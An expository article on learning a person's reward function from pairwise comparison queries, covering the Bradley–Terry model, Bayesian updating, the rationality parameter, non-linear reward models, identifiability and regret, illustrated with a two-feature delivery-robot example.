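# Learning a person's reward function by asking questions, and estimating the error of the result

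## The task and the question-and-answer loop

A reward function assigns a number to every possible behaviour of a machine, with higher numbers for behaviour that a person wants more. Engineers need one for reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries many behaviours and gradually favours those that score well. Reward learning is the attempt to recover the function from a person instead of writing it by hand. In one common form, a program repeatedly shows the person two behaviours and asks which is better, then uses the answers to estimate how much the person cares about speed, safety and other qualities. Nobody sees the person's true reward function, so the size of the error in the recovered one is unknown. Much of the research is about estimating that error and choosing questions that reduce it.

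The methods are used for both robots and language models. A robot's reward often depends on a few measured quantities, each with a numerical weight that an engineer can interpret. A language model's reward usually comes from a second neural network that takes a reply and outputs a score, and this network's parameters mean little to a person reading them.

### Why people struggle to write a reward down

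A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a task made up of successive steps. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, give three reasons why people find it hard to specify a reward function. People have preferences but no exact numbers for them. A task may contain a great many situations and actions, and each needs a number. People also easily confuse the value of a situation itself with the value of the situations it leads to.

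That last confusion affects experts too. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 experts in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a toy task. A character on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another, should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, and can eat only when it is not thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. 53% of the experts wrote rewards whose best-scoring behaviour differed significantly from what they intended. For example, if the reward for being hungry but not thirsty is at least as high as the reward for being fed, it is optimal to walk to the water and drink forever. The experts tended to judge how good each step looked, whereas the learning algorithm adds up rewards over the whole episode. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92%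 said they had found their latest reward function by trial and error.

Language models can speed up the writing of reward code, but someone still has to check whether a high score means behaviour that people want. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that the reward code these models produce typically far surpasses what humans write. The paper also compared benchmark scores with human judgement, using a very small panel of two of its own authors. On simulated walking and crawling tasks for a human-shaped robot, 9 of 67 trained controllers earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. In a simulation of care work, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

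### Why demonstrations can mislead

An alternative to asking questions is to have the person demonstrate the task and let a program infer the reward from the demonstration, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, points out that people often demonstrate a task poorly for reasons unrelated to their preferences, such as the difficulty of steering a robot arm with many joints by remote control. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that demonstrations do not in general determine a single reward, and that a learner that relies on them has difficulty outperforming its teacher.

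Even when people perform a task well, their behavior may not show what they want. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive a simulated test track. On a later day, the students rode as passengers in simulated cars with four driving styles, not knowing that one was their own. They tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, but believed that the style they preferred was theirs. A car trained on their recorded driving would therefore have learned a style they did not want. The sample was small and young, and the simulator posed no real danger, but the same mismatch is plausible well beyond this study because a passenger's experience differs from a driver's.

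### Why comparing is easier

Suppose instead that the person only watches and judges. They could score each behaviour, but scores need a shared scale. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) notes that raters need careful training on the scale, and that scores vary between people and from day to day for the same person. In one case it describes, researchers ran eight extra experiments to put the scores from seven sessions on the same scale.

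People can compare two options without placing either on a scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judging paintings agreed with one another more when choosing between two paintings than when scoring them, in at least 14 of the 15 combinations of painting category and aesthetic quality. Comparisons also tend to be quicker. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, participants finished each page about six seconds faster when choosing between two clips than when rating them.

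A comparison gives little information per answer. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) notes that a score out of 100 can take a hundred values, while a choice between two items yields a single bit. But it also found, across a variety of tasks, that individual scores were often significantly noisier than individual comparisons, and that comparisons gave more accurate estimates than scores when their noise was low enough.

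*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compares the workload ratings of 12 people who answered comparison questions about a robot arm with those of 12 others who had physically guided an arm through corrections. Answering questions was clearly less physically demanding, with an average rating of 3.8 against 31.7. Overall workload was also lower, 17.4 against 24.2, but with groups this small, the difference could be due to chance. Whether answering questions takes less mental effort remains open.

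### Origins

Decision analysts faced the same difficulty long before anyone trained a robot this way. They wanted to know a person's utility function, which assigns a number to how much the person values each outcome, but found that people could not state these numbers reliably. In one of their methods, the standard gamble, the person instead chooses between two options, one of which depends on chance. Regan and Boutilier extended this kind of elicitation to tasks with many successive steps. Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from qualitative judgements such as "this behaviour is better than that one", to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011.

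In robotics, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues had the system itself construct the pairs of behaviours to ask about, in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). The same year, Paul Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train neural networks. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) credits them with the formulation that most later work follows, in which people tend to prefer the behaviour with the higher total reward. Developers of language models then adopted the approach under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback.

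### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory is one complete piece of behaviour that the person can judge, such as a robot's path from start to goal or a language model's reply. For a robot, it is the sequence of situations the robot passes through and the actions it takes.

A feature is a measured property of a trajectory. Merker and colleagues, for instance, used four features for an arm carrying a cup of coffee: its distance from a laptop, its height above the table, its distance from a person and how upright it held the cup. They measured each feature at every moment and summed it along the path. Bıyık notes that a feature can also be any function of the whole trajectory. Researchers write the list of feature values for a trajectory ξ as φ(ξ).

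Each feature has a weight, a number for how much it counts in the reward, and w stands for the list of weights. The linear reward multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results:

R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖφₖ(ξ)

where k is the number of features. With the features fixed, learning the reward means learning k numbers.

A weighted sum can capture much of the subtlety of human wishes through its features. For example, the difference between being three and four metres from a person matters far less than the difference between touching them and being one metre away. A feature that counts the seconds spent within one metre captures this without any change to the formula. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, defend the linear form on these grounds, and also because people can interpret it. Its weakness is its fixed list of features.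 If the person cares about noise and no feature measures it, no setting of the weights can represent that preference. A neural reward model avoids the fixed list by learning its own internal features, but it has far more parameters to estimate.

### The loop

The procedure starts with a set of candidate reward functions and a probability for each. Shi and Knox don't use probabilities and instead keep every weight vector that agrees with the answers so far. In both cases, the program keeps many possible reward functions rather than a single guess.

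The program then chooses a query, which is a single question to the person, usually a choice between two trajectories. A query is useful when the candidate rewards imply different answers to it. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea by drawing possible rewards from the current distribution, treating each in turn as the true one, and generating pairs of trajectories that bring out the differences between the rewards.

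After the person answers, the program raises the probability of the candidate reward functions under which that answer was likely and lowers that of the others. The resulting distribution is the posterior. The update depends on a response model, an assumption about how probable each answer is given the person's true reward. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring A to B rises with A's advantage in reward. In Shi and Knox's version, every answer is treated as correct, so each one removes the part of the region that contradicts it.

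Finally, the program estimates how much error remains, then either asks another question or stops. Shi and Knox's method stops once the region has shrunk to a preset tolerance. Bıyık's method weighs the expected information from another question against the burden of asking it.

A user study by Merker and colleagues illustrates the whole loop. The researchers told 12 participants what the robot should do with a mug of coffee (keep it upright, stay close to the table, stay away from the laptop and the person) and showed them three trajectories selected using a preset "true" reward. Participants then answered ten queries for each of two versions of the task. The program recomputed its posterior after every answer, so later queries depended on earlier answers. Because the researchers had set the true reward, they could measure exactly how well the recovered one did. That check isn't possible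 with a real customer, so the program must estimate its remaining error from the answers and its assumptions about them, which is the hardest step in the loop.

The loop can also be used with neural networks. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) samples whole networks instead of weight vectors, which is much harder because networks have so many parameters.

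### A delivery robot with two features

Take a robot that carries parcels through a building where people walk about. Its reward has two features, speed and clearance from people, each on a scale where higher means more. The program considers three weight vectors, with the weight on speed first:

| Candidate | Weights (speed, clearance) | What the person cares about | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
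| Speed only | (1, 0) | Fast delivery | 1/3 |
| Clearance only | (0, 1) | Distance from people | 1/3 |
| Balanced | (0.707, 0.707) | Both, equally | 1/3 |

The value 0.707 gives the third weight vector the same length as the other two, so the candidates differ only in what they favour.

In the first query, the person chooses between two trajectories, A and B. The robot goes faster in A and leaves people more room in B. The feature difference, A minus B, is (2, −2), which means A scores two units higher on speed and two units lower on clearance.

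### Four ways to end up with the wrong reward

The simplest cause of error is too few answers. Bıyık notes that a demonstration shows an action at every moment, while a comparison shows only which of two trajectories the person chose. People also make mistakes or hesitate, so a single choice of A over B is not enough to tell which of the three candidates is right. This sampling error shrinks as informative answers accumulate.

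Some differences between rewards don't affect the person's answers. For example, multiplying both of the robot's weights by ten doesn't change which behaviour is best, and a person who always picks the better trajectory will make the same choices. Shi and Knox therefore learn only the direction of the weight vector. Other undetected differences can be harmful. If every trajectory the robot can show gains speed only by giving up clearance at one fixed rate, the answers show which way to make that trade but not how much each feature counts by itself. This matters when the robot moves to a wider building where it could have both speed and clearance.

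The response model may also be wrong. Merker and colleagues observe that the usual model assumes people respond to reward alone and leaves out attention. Suppose the person judging the delivery robot cares about clearance but cannot easily see it on the screen, and so goes by speed. They will repeatedly choose A, and the program will estimate that clearance is worth nothing. A hundred more such answers would only raise the probability it assigns to that wrong estimate. Attention does seem to matter in practice. In the coffee study, naming the feature to watch before the queries significantly improved the recovered reward. A feature missing from the reward causes similar errors. Both faults are called misspecification, and more answers do not necessarily remove the error they cause.

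A learned reward can fit every answer and still fail on behaviour unlike anything the person judged. Sadigh and colleagues warn that the learned reward depends strongly on the environments and trajectories seen during training. Safety filters can make this worse because the robot then shows people only acceptable behaviour. Merker and colleagues cite work finding that reward models calibrated on such data give too much reward to behaviour that people reject. They therefore drew their own queries in simulation, where a robot arm can swing hot coffee at someone without hurting them.

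## How answers are turned into a reward estimate

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of an answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A over B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When the rewards are equal, the person is equally likely to choose either trajectory. If A's reward is one unit higher, the person chooses A 73% of the time. This rises to 88% for a difference of two units and 98% for four.

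The delivery robot's feature difference is (2, −2). For the Speed only candidate, the reward difference is 2, so the answer "A" has probability 0.881. For Clearance only, the reward difference is −2 and the probability is 0.119. For Balanced, the reward difference is 0 and the probability is 0.5.

The Bradley–Terry model dates from 1952. It works like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) make this comparison in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, by Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), examines what would have to be true of people for the formula to hold. In their account, each judge adds a personal bias to the true reward of each option and picks the option with the larger total, so answers look random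 because judges differ. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. A normal distribution gives a similar curve, the probit, under which large mistakes are rarer.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the formula differently. Of all the ways a person could choose and still earn a given average reward, the formula describes the most random, so it makes no further assumption about the person. That is a good reason to use it when nothing else is known, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

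The same idea covers a choice among K trajectories:

P(choose ξᵢ) = exp(R(ξᵢ)) / (exp(R(ξ₁)) + … + exp(R(ξ_K)))

With K = 2, this is the Bradley–Terry model again. The model implies that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on the other options offered. That is doubtful when a third option is nearly a copy of A, since people who like A would probably divide their choices between the two.

### Updating the candidates

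Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into an update. The program multiplies each candidate's current probability by its likelihood, meaning the probability of the actual answer under that candidate. It then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. Suppose the person chooses A:

| Candidate | Before | Likelihood of "A" | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 0.333 | 0.881 | 0.294 | 0.59 |
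| Clearance only | 0.333 | 0.119 | 0.040 | 0.08 |
| Balanced | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.33 |

Speed only is now about seven times as probable as Clearance only. The probability of Balanced stays at a third, because a person who weighs both features equally has no reason to prefer either trajectory. If the robot had to act now, it could average the candidates' weights in proportion to their probabilities, which gives roughly 0.82 for speed and 0.32 for clearance.

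After several answers, the program multiplies the starting distribution, or prior, by all the likelihoods:

p(w | answers) ∝ p(w) × P(answer₁ | w) × P(answer₂ | w) × …

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". This multiplication assumes that each answer depends only on the current query and the person's weights. The assumption fails if the person gets tired or tries to stay consistent with an earlier answer.

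A real system considers far more than three candidates. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, start with a uniform distribution over every weight vector of length at most 1. The total to divide by is then an integral over all of those vectors, which has no simple formula. The usual solution is to draw a large sample of weight vectors from the posterior, which can be done without computing the total.

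The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm does this with a random walk:

1. Start at some weight vector w and compute its prior times its likelihoods.
2. Propose a nearby vector w′ at random and compute the same product for it.
3. If the product is higher at w′, move there. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two products, and otherwise stay.
4. Record the current position and repeat.

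The unknown total cancels out of the ratio. In the delivery example, a walk at Speed only would accept a proposed move to Balanced with probability 0.5 / 0.881, or about 0.57, and would always accept the reverse move. In the long run, the walk visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability. The average of the recorded vectors estimates the weights, and their spread shows how uncertain that estimate is.

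Sampling takes time while the person waits for the next question. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) speeds it up by replacing the logistic likelihood with a simpler function. This function is 1 if the weights favour the option the person chose, and shrinks exponentially the more they favour the other one. It loses some information. For the delivery robot, it gives Speed only and Balanced the same likelihood of 1, so the answer "A" leaves each at 0.47 and no longer separates them.

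### Mistakes and the rationality parameter

Suppose the person cares only about clearance and chose A by mistake. A program that assumes people never err would conclude that w · (2, −2) is greater than zero and assign the true weights a probability of zero. No later answer could raise that probability, because zero times any likelihood is zero.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same slip lowers the probability of "Clearance only" to 0.08. If the person then answers "B" to three more queries with the same feature difference, it recovers to 0.56, compared with 0.43 for "Balanced" and 0.01 for "Speed only".

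How quickly the program should recover depends on how often people slip. Researchers express this with a number β, called the rationality parameter or rationality coefficient:

P(A over B) = σ(β × (R(A) − R(B)))

At β = 0, the person chooses between the two trajectories at random. As β grows, they pick the better one more reliably. Someone who cares only about speed chooses A 73% of the time at β = 0.5, 88% at β = 1 and 99.8% at β = 3. Many systems leave β at 1.

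Doubling β has the same effect on the answers as doubling every weight, so Kaufmann and colleagues point out that estimating β requires a calibration reward, one whose values the researchers already know. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) gave people a known reward, asked them to respond as if it were their own, and chose the β that made the responses most probable. They acknowledge that this procedure is awkward outside a laboratory because it assumes that people can adopt someone else's reward on request.

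Overestimating β is dangerous because, as Ghosal and colleagues prove, the likelihood of the true reward after one mistaken answer falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the delivery example, the slip has a likelihood under the true reward of 0.119 at β = 1, about 0.0025 at β = 3 and about two in a billion at β = 10. Using β = 10 is in effect a return to assuming that people never err. In simulated navigation tasks, the robot lost more true reward from overestimating β than from underestimating it, so Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side.

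The simulations support that advice better than one of the paper's proofs does. A single comparison disproves the proof's conclusion that when a person never errs, the true reward is a best-fitting reward at any β. A person with weights (0.8, 0.6) would correctly choose A, but at β = 1 that answer has a likelihood of 0.60 under their own weights and 0.88 under Speed only, so Speed only fits better. A low β also has the drawback that the program learns less from each good answer.

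Getting β right may matter less for comparisons than for other kinds of feedback. In a study of seven people by Ghosal and colleagues, participants answered comparisons almost perfectly, so fitting β made little difference. Fitting β did help with demonstrations, for which the researchers had deliberately made the controls slippery.

A model with a single β also predicts almost no mistakes when one option is much better, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The probability of any answer then stays between 0.05 and 0.95, so one answer can shift the odds between two candidate rewards by at most a factor of 19.

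β can also differ from answer to answer. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model estimate how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced each choice, and lower β for the suspect ones. They trained on simulated preferences that favoured the biased reply three times out of four, and the resulting models chose biased replies less often than models trained with a fixed β. The method depends on the judge, because lowering β only weakens a bad answer and never reverses it.

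### Finding the single best-fitting reward

Instead of keeping a whole distribution, a program can look for the one set of weights that makes the observed answers most probable. This is maximum-likelihood estimation. Let ψᵢ be the features of the chosen trajectory minus those of the rejected one in query i. With β set to 1, the answers together have probability σ(w · ψ₁) × σ(w · ψ₂) × …, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

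log-likelihood(w) = log σ(w · ψ₁) + log σ(w · ψ₂) + …

This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with feature differences as its inputs. It needs no constant term because swapping the labels A and B must swap the two probabilities. The sum has no misleading local peaks, so a computer can climb to the top by following the slope:

slope = (1 − σ(w · ψ₁)) ψ₁ + (1 − σ(w · ψ₂)) ψ₂ + …

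Each answer shifts the weights towards the features of the chosen trajectory. The shift is large when the current weights made the answer improbable and close to zero when they already predicted it.

With few answers, the best-fitting weights can be absurd. After the single answer "A", the log-likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow in the direction (1, −1), so it has no maximum. Limiting the weight vector to length 1 gives the estimate (0.707, −0.707), which describes a person who wants the robot to pass as close to people as it can. These weights fit the answer best, but few people would consider them the most likely explanation. A prior reduces this risk by giving such weights a low probability before any answers are seen. Many systems subtract a penalty for large weights from the log-likelihood, which has the same effect as a bell-shaped prior centred on zero.

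Maximum likelihood takes much less computation than sampling and works with very large numbers of parameters, but it returns only one reward function and doesn't indicate how many others would fit the answers nearly as well.

### Rewards that are not weighted sums

A weighted sum of speed and clearance can't express a person's preference for a robot that moves at a moderate pace, because the sum either rises or falls steadily as speed increases. An engineer would have to think to add a feature such as "distance from walking pace" to capture this preference.

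*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) instead lets the reward be any smooth function of the features. It models the reward with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The model assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards, and a formula called the kernel sets how quickly that similarity decreases as the features grow further apart. An answer about two trajectories therefore also changes the reward estimates for similar trajectories.

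Because the method models the answers with a probit curve, the exact posterior is no longer a Gaussian process. The researchers therefore use the Laplace approximation. They find the most probable reward values given the answers, then fit a bell-shaped distribution around them, with its width set by the curvature of the log-probability at its peak. A sharper peak means that the answers determine the reward more precisely. The result is an expected reward and a variance for any trajectory.

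One experiment compared a Gaussian process reward with a linear one, using a robot arm that played a kind of mini-golf. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, and each of ten users gave the eight targets different scores. With a linear reward, the best shot always lies near a corner of the range of speeds and angles, so the robot could never learn to aim for a target in the middle. After 15 queries, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of users' answers to new questions, against 62% for the linear reward. Users rated the final shot 6.9 out of 9 with the Gaussian process and 3.4 with the linear reward. The task was well suited to exposing the flaw in a linear reward, and the accuracy figures rest on only five test questions per user. The ratings are more informative because they concern what the robot did.

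In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually matched it. The Gaussian process needs heavy computation when there are many features, and someone still has to choose those features. Because it fits a smooth function, it can only approximate a sudden change, such as the difference between nearly touching a person and hitting them.

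A neural reward model can learn its own features from raw input. Christiano and colleagues trained a network to assign a reward to each moment of a video clip, then put the summed rewards of two clips into the Bradley–Terry formula. Summing assumes that the person doesn't care when in the clip something good happens. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each query is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the person's answer. If the network gives A a probability of 0.881, the loss is 0.13 when the person chooses A and 2.13 when they choose B. Minimising this loss is the same as maximising the likelihood, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences.

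A network with many parameters can also memorise the answers it is trained on. To limit this, Christiano and colleagues held out about a third of the answers and adjusted the penalty on large parameters until the loss on the held-out answers was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers.

For language models, engineers usually start from a model that has already learned to predict text. They replace its last layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single score, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes. The rest of the network condenses the prompt and reply into a list of numbers, called features, and the new layer computes the score as a weighted sum of them. The 7-billion-parameter version of the LLaMA model has 4,096 features. This last step is the familiar linear reward, except that training changes the features as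 well as the weights.

The reward estimate depends mostly on these learned features, because each reply typically appears in just one comparison and the network can score it only by its resemblance to other replies. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public contest between chatbots, in which 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, enough to give each model its own score. They prove that the error in the predicted preferences shrinks to zero as comparisons accumulate, provided that the true reward is smooth enough and training comes close to the best fit. But the guaranteed rate slows drastically as the number of features grows. With 4,096 features and a typical degree of smoothness, a million times more comparisons would improve the main term of the bound by less than 1%, so the theorem can't explain any success reward models have with realistic amounts of data.

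Linear rewards, Gaussian processes and neural networks, however flexible, all give each reply a single number, so none of them can represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no reward fits the preferences exactly, the best-fitting one depends on which pairs people compared. With these circular preferences, all three replies would get the same reward if each pair were compared equally often, but A would get a higher reward than B if most comparisons were between A and B.

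### Starting from demonstrations

So far the prior has treated all weights as equally plausible. A demonstration can narrow it before the first question. Palan and colleagues treat a demonstration as a noisy choice among all the trajectories the person could have produced. They give each weight vector a starting probability of

p(w | demonstration) ∝ exp(β_D × w · φ(demonstration))

and then update it with the answers to comparisons as before. β_D is a separate rationality parameter for demonstrations. In Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, it is just 0.02, while comparisons have the usual value of 1. At 0.02, a ten-unit difference in reward shifts the odds between two weight vectors by a factor of 1.2. At 1, the factor would be about 22,000. The demonstration therefore tilts the prior gently, and later answers can overrule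 it. This matters when people demonstrate something other than what they want, as the drivers in Basu and colleagues' study did.

The formula leaves out the denominator of a full choice model, a sum over all possible trajectories that depends on the weights. Without it, features the person had no control over count as evidence of what they value. For example, if every corridor is wide, any demonstration has plenty of clearance, so the program infers that the person values clearance.

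Starting from a demonstration still saved many queries in simulations of driving, landing a spacecraft and reaching with a robot arm. With one demonstration and ten queries, Palan and colleagues recovered the weights as accurately as they would have without a demonstration using 30 queries for driving, 35 for landing and 20 for reaching. (They describe runs of 25 queries, so the 30 and 35 are presumably extrapolations.) But on the robot arm, where good demonstrations were harder to produce, learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one, because the three concentrated the prior in the wrong place.

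The researchers also had 15 people train a real robot arm in two ways: with five demonstrations alone, and with one demonstration followed by 15 queries. Participants significantly preferred the robot trained with queries. Some of the robots trained on demonstrations alone learned to avoid the obstacle so strongly that they never reached for the goal. The study shows the value of adding queries to demonstrations, but because every robot was trained with at least one demonstration, only the simulations show the value of adding demonstrations to queries.

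Bıyık and colleagues prove that a program that uses both demonstrations and comparisons learns at least as much by taking the demonstrations first, because it can then use them to choose its questions. The proof assumes that the demonstrations are available either way. When a program must choose which to ask for next, Ghosal and colleagues found that the better choice depends on β. Demonstrations give more information when people perform the task well, and comparisons give more when people perform it badly.

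## What answers cannot determine, and how reward error is measured

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so any change to a reward function that preserves those differences does not change the probability of any answer. No number of answers can therefore show which version is the person's. Some of these changes never affect what a robot does, and a sensible measure of error should ignore them.

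### Changes that answers cannot detect

The simplest thing answers cannot determine is a constant added to every trajectory's reward. If trajectories A and B have rewards of 8 and 6, adding 5 to both gives 13 and 11, and the person still chooses A 88% of the time. The constant has to be added once per trajectory. Adding one point per step would add ten more points to a 30-step delivery than to a 20-step delivery, which could change the answer.

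Rescaling the reward does change the differences in reward, but a change in β can cancel the effect. For example, weights (0.8, 0.6) with β = 2 give the same answer probabilities as weights (1.6, 1.2) with β = 1. The answers therefore determine the scale only if β is already known. The scale matters when an engineer weighs the reward against something else, such as the cost of electricity.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Give each place in the delivery robot's building a number, called its potential: 0 at the depot, 3 in the corridor, 5 in the lift and 10 at the office. At every step, add the potential of the new place to the reward and subtract that of the old one. A robot that takes the corridor gains 3 and then 7. One that takes the lift gains 5 and then 5. Both gain 10 in total, so a comparison between them comes out as before. In symbols, the new reward for a step is

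R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the situation before the step, a is the action, s′ is the situation after it and Φ is the potential. The discount factor γ is at most 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In the delivery example it is 1. Over a whole trajectory the intermediate potentials cancel, which leaves only a term for the end and a term for the start.

If one trajectory ends at the office and the other in the corridor, shaping adds 7 points to the office's advantage. Had the two been equally good, the predicted chance of choosing the office would rise from 50% to 99.9%, so answers could expose the change. In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the final term to nothing, and only the start matters. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, prove that shaping is then certain to preserve the order of two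 behaviours exactly when both start from the same distribution of situations. Engineers often add shaping on purpose, to reward progress and speed up training, because it never changes which policy is best. (A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation.)

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what remains unknown after unlimited Bradley–Terry answers with a known β. If people compare fragments of every length, including a single step against nothing, the answers determine the reward of every step that can occur. If they compare only complete trajectories, the answers cannot determine shaping that gives every starting point the same potential, or the rewards of steps the robot can never reach. Those unreachable steps can matter later. For example, if the stairwell is locked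 during training and unlocked afterwards, the answers contain no information about the reward for driving down it.

Demonstrations determine less about a reward function than comparisons of trajectories do. Suppose that pressing a lift button works half the time. A reward of 10 when the lift comes and 0 when it doesn't has the same average as a reward of 5 either way, so both lead to the same behaviour. In a building where the lift always comes, pressing the button earns 10 under the first reward and 5 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that with this kind of ambiguity, the learned reward can take practically any average value wherever the new building's probabilities differ from the old one's. Someone who compares trajectories can see whether the lift came, so their answers distinguish the two rewards.

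### Order and size

A delivery can fail, arrive late or arrive promptly. One reward function gives these outcomes 0, 1 and 10, and another gives them 0, 9 and 10. Both rank the outcomes in the same order, so a person who never makes a mistake would compare any two of them the same way under either function. But a shortcut that leads to a prompt delivery half the time and a failure otherwise has an average reward of 5, which is better than a late delivery under the first function and worse under the second.

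Noisy answers can distinguish the two functions because mistakes are more common when the options are close. Turning the Bradley–Terry formula around gives the difference in reward:

R(A) − R(B) = log(p / (1 − p)) / β

where p is how often the person chooses A. Skalse and colleagues conclude that noisy comparisons leave less ambiguity than perfect ones, but warn that this depends on the exact form of the noise. If people press the wrong button one time in ten whatever the options, they choose the better one 90% of the time in every comparison, and the mistakes say nothing about size.

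The conclusion also assumes unlimited data, which matters a lot when differences in reward are large. At β = 1, a person makes about one mistake in 8,100 answers when one option is better by nine units, and about one in 22,000 when it is better by ten, so no real study would tell the two differences apart directly.

If the reward is linear, we can also learn sizes from how much of one feature a person will trade for another. Someone who gives up one unit of clearance for two units of speed, but not for one, puts between one and two times as much weight on clearance as on speed. Shi and Knox's method relies on choices like these and doesn't need the person to make mistakes, but it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features.

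A person's choices between gambles also show the relative sizes of differences in reward, which is why decision analysts used the standard gamble. The person chooses between a certain late delivery and a gamble that ends in either a prompt delivery or a failure. They are indifferent when the chance of a prompt delivery is 10% under the first reward function and 90% under the second.

### Decisions made under uncertainty

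*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) applies the same idea to decisions that people make anyway. In one example, an emergency room doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from leaving a heart attack untreated. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is c(1 − q) from treating and (1 − c)q from not treating, so treating is better when q is greater than c. A doctor who treats at 30% but not at 20% therefore has a c between 0.2 and 0.3. A value of 0.25 would mean that missing a heart attack is three times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily.

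An observer can then find c by seeing where the decisions switch. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if the decision maker always minimises expected cost, the observer can estimate c to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, from log(2/δ) / (pε) decisions, where p measures how densely the cases cluster around the switching point. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p is 1, and the observer needs 74 decisions to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the switching point are a tenth as common, the observer needs 738.

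When the correct decision is always obvious, p is zero and no number of decisions is enough. Nobody would quarantine a traveller who tested negative for a dangerous disease on a perfectly accurate test, so that decision shows nothing about how a government weighs freedom of movement against public health. A decision about a traveller with some symptoms and no test result reveals much more.

The observer has to know the probabilities behind each decision, which is a demanding requirement in a hospital. A system that writes its own questions can meet it by stating the odds. The theory can allow for a doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, but if the observer doesn't know which information the doctor ignores, the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. The theory also assumes that people minimise expected loss, and behavioural economists have documented many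 ways in which they don't.

### Comparing classes of rewards

The average size of the difference between the learned and true rewards can be a very misleading measure of error, as *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows. Multiplying a reward by a thousand gives one that is numerically far from the original, although both rank all behaviour the same way. If a reward's values are tiny, negating it changes them very little but reverses its ranking of all behaviour.

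A good measure therefore compares classes of reward functions, where functions in the same class differ only in harmless ways and have zero distance between them. Which differences are harmless depends on how people will use the reward. For example, a measure can safely ignore steps that can't occur in a robot's current building only if the robot will stay there.

### Regret

Regret is the true reward that the robot loses by acting on the learned reward:

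regret = R(ξ*) − R(ξ̂)

where R is the true reward, ξ* is the trajectory that is best under it and ξ̂ is the trajectory that is best under the learned reward. When chance affects what happens, the same formula applies to policies, with each policy's average total reward in place of the reward of a single trajectory.

Suppose the delivery robot's true weights are (0.8, 0.6) and the learned ones are (0.6, 0.8). It can make a fast trip with features (10, 0) or a careful one with features (0, 10). The true rewards are 8 and 6, but the robot chooses the careful trip because it scores higher under the learned weights, so the regret is 2. This is a quarter of the best available reward, but the whole gap between the best and worst options. Adding a constant to every trip's reward changes the first fraction but not the second, so the second is the safer way to report regret.

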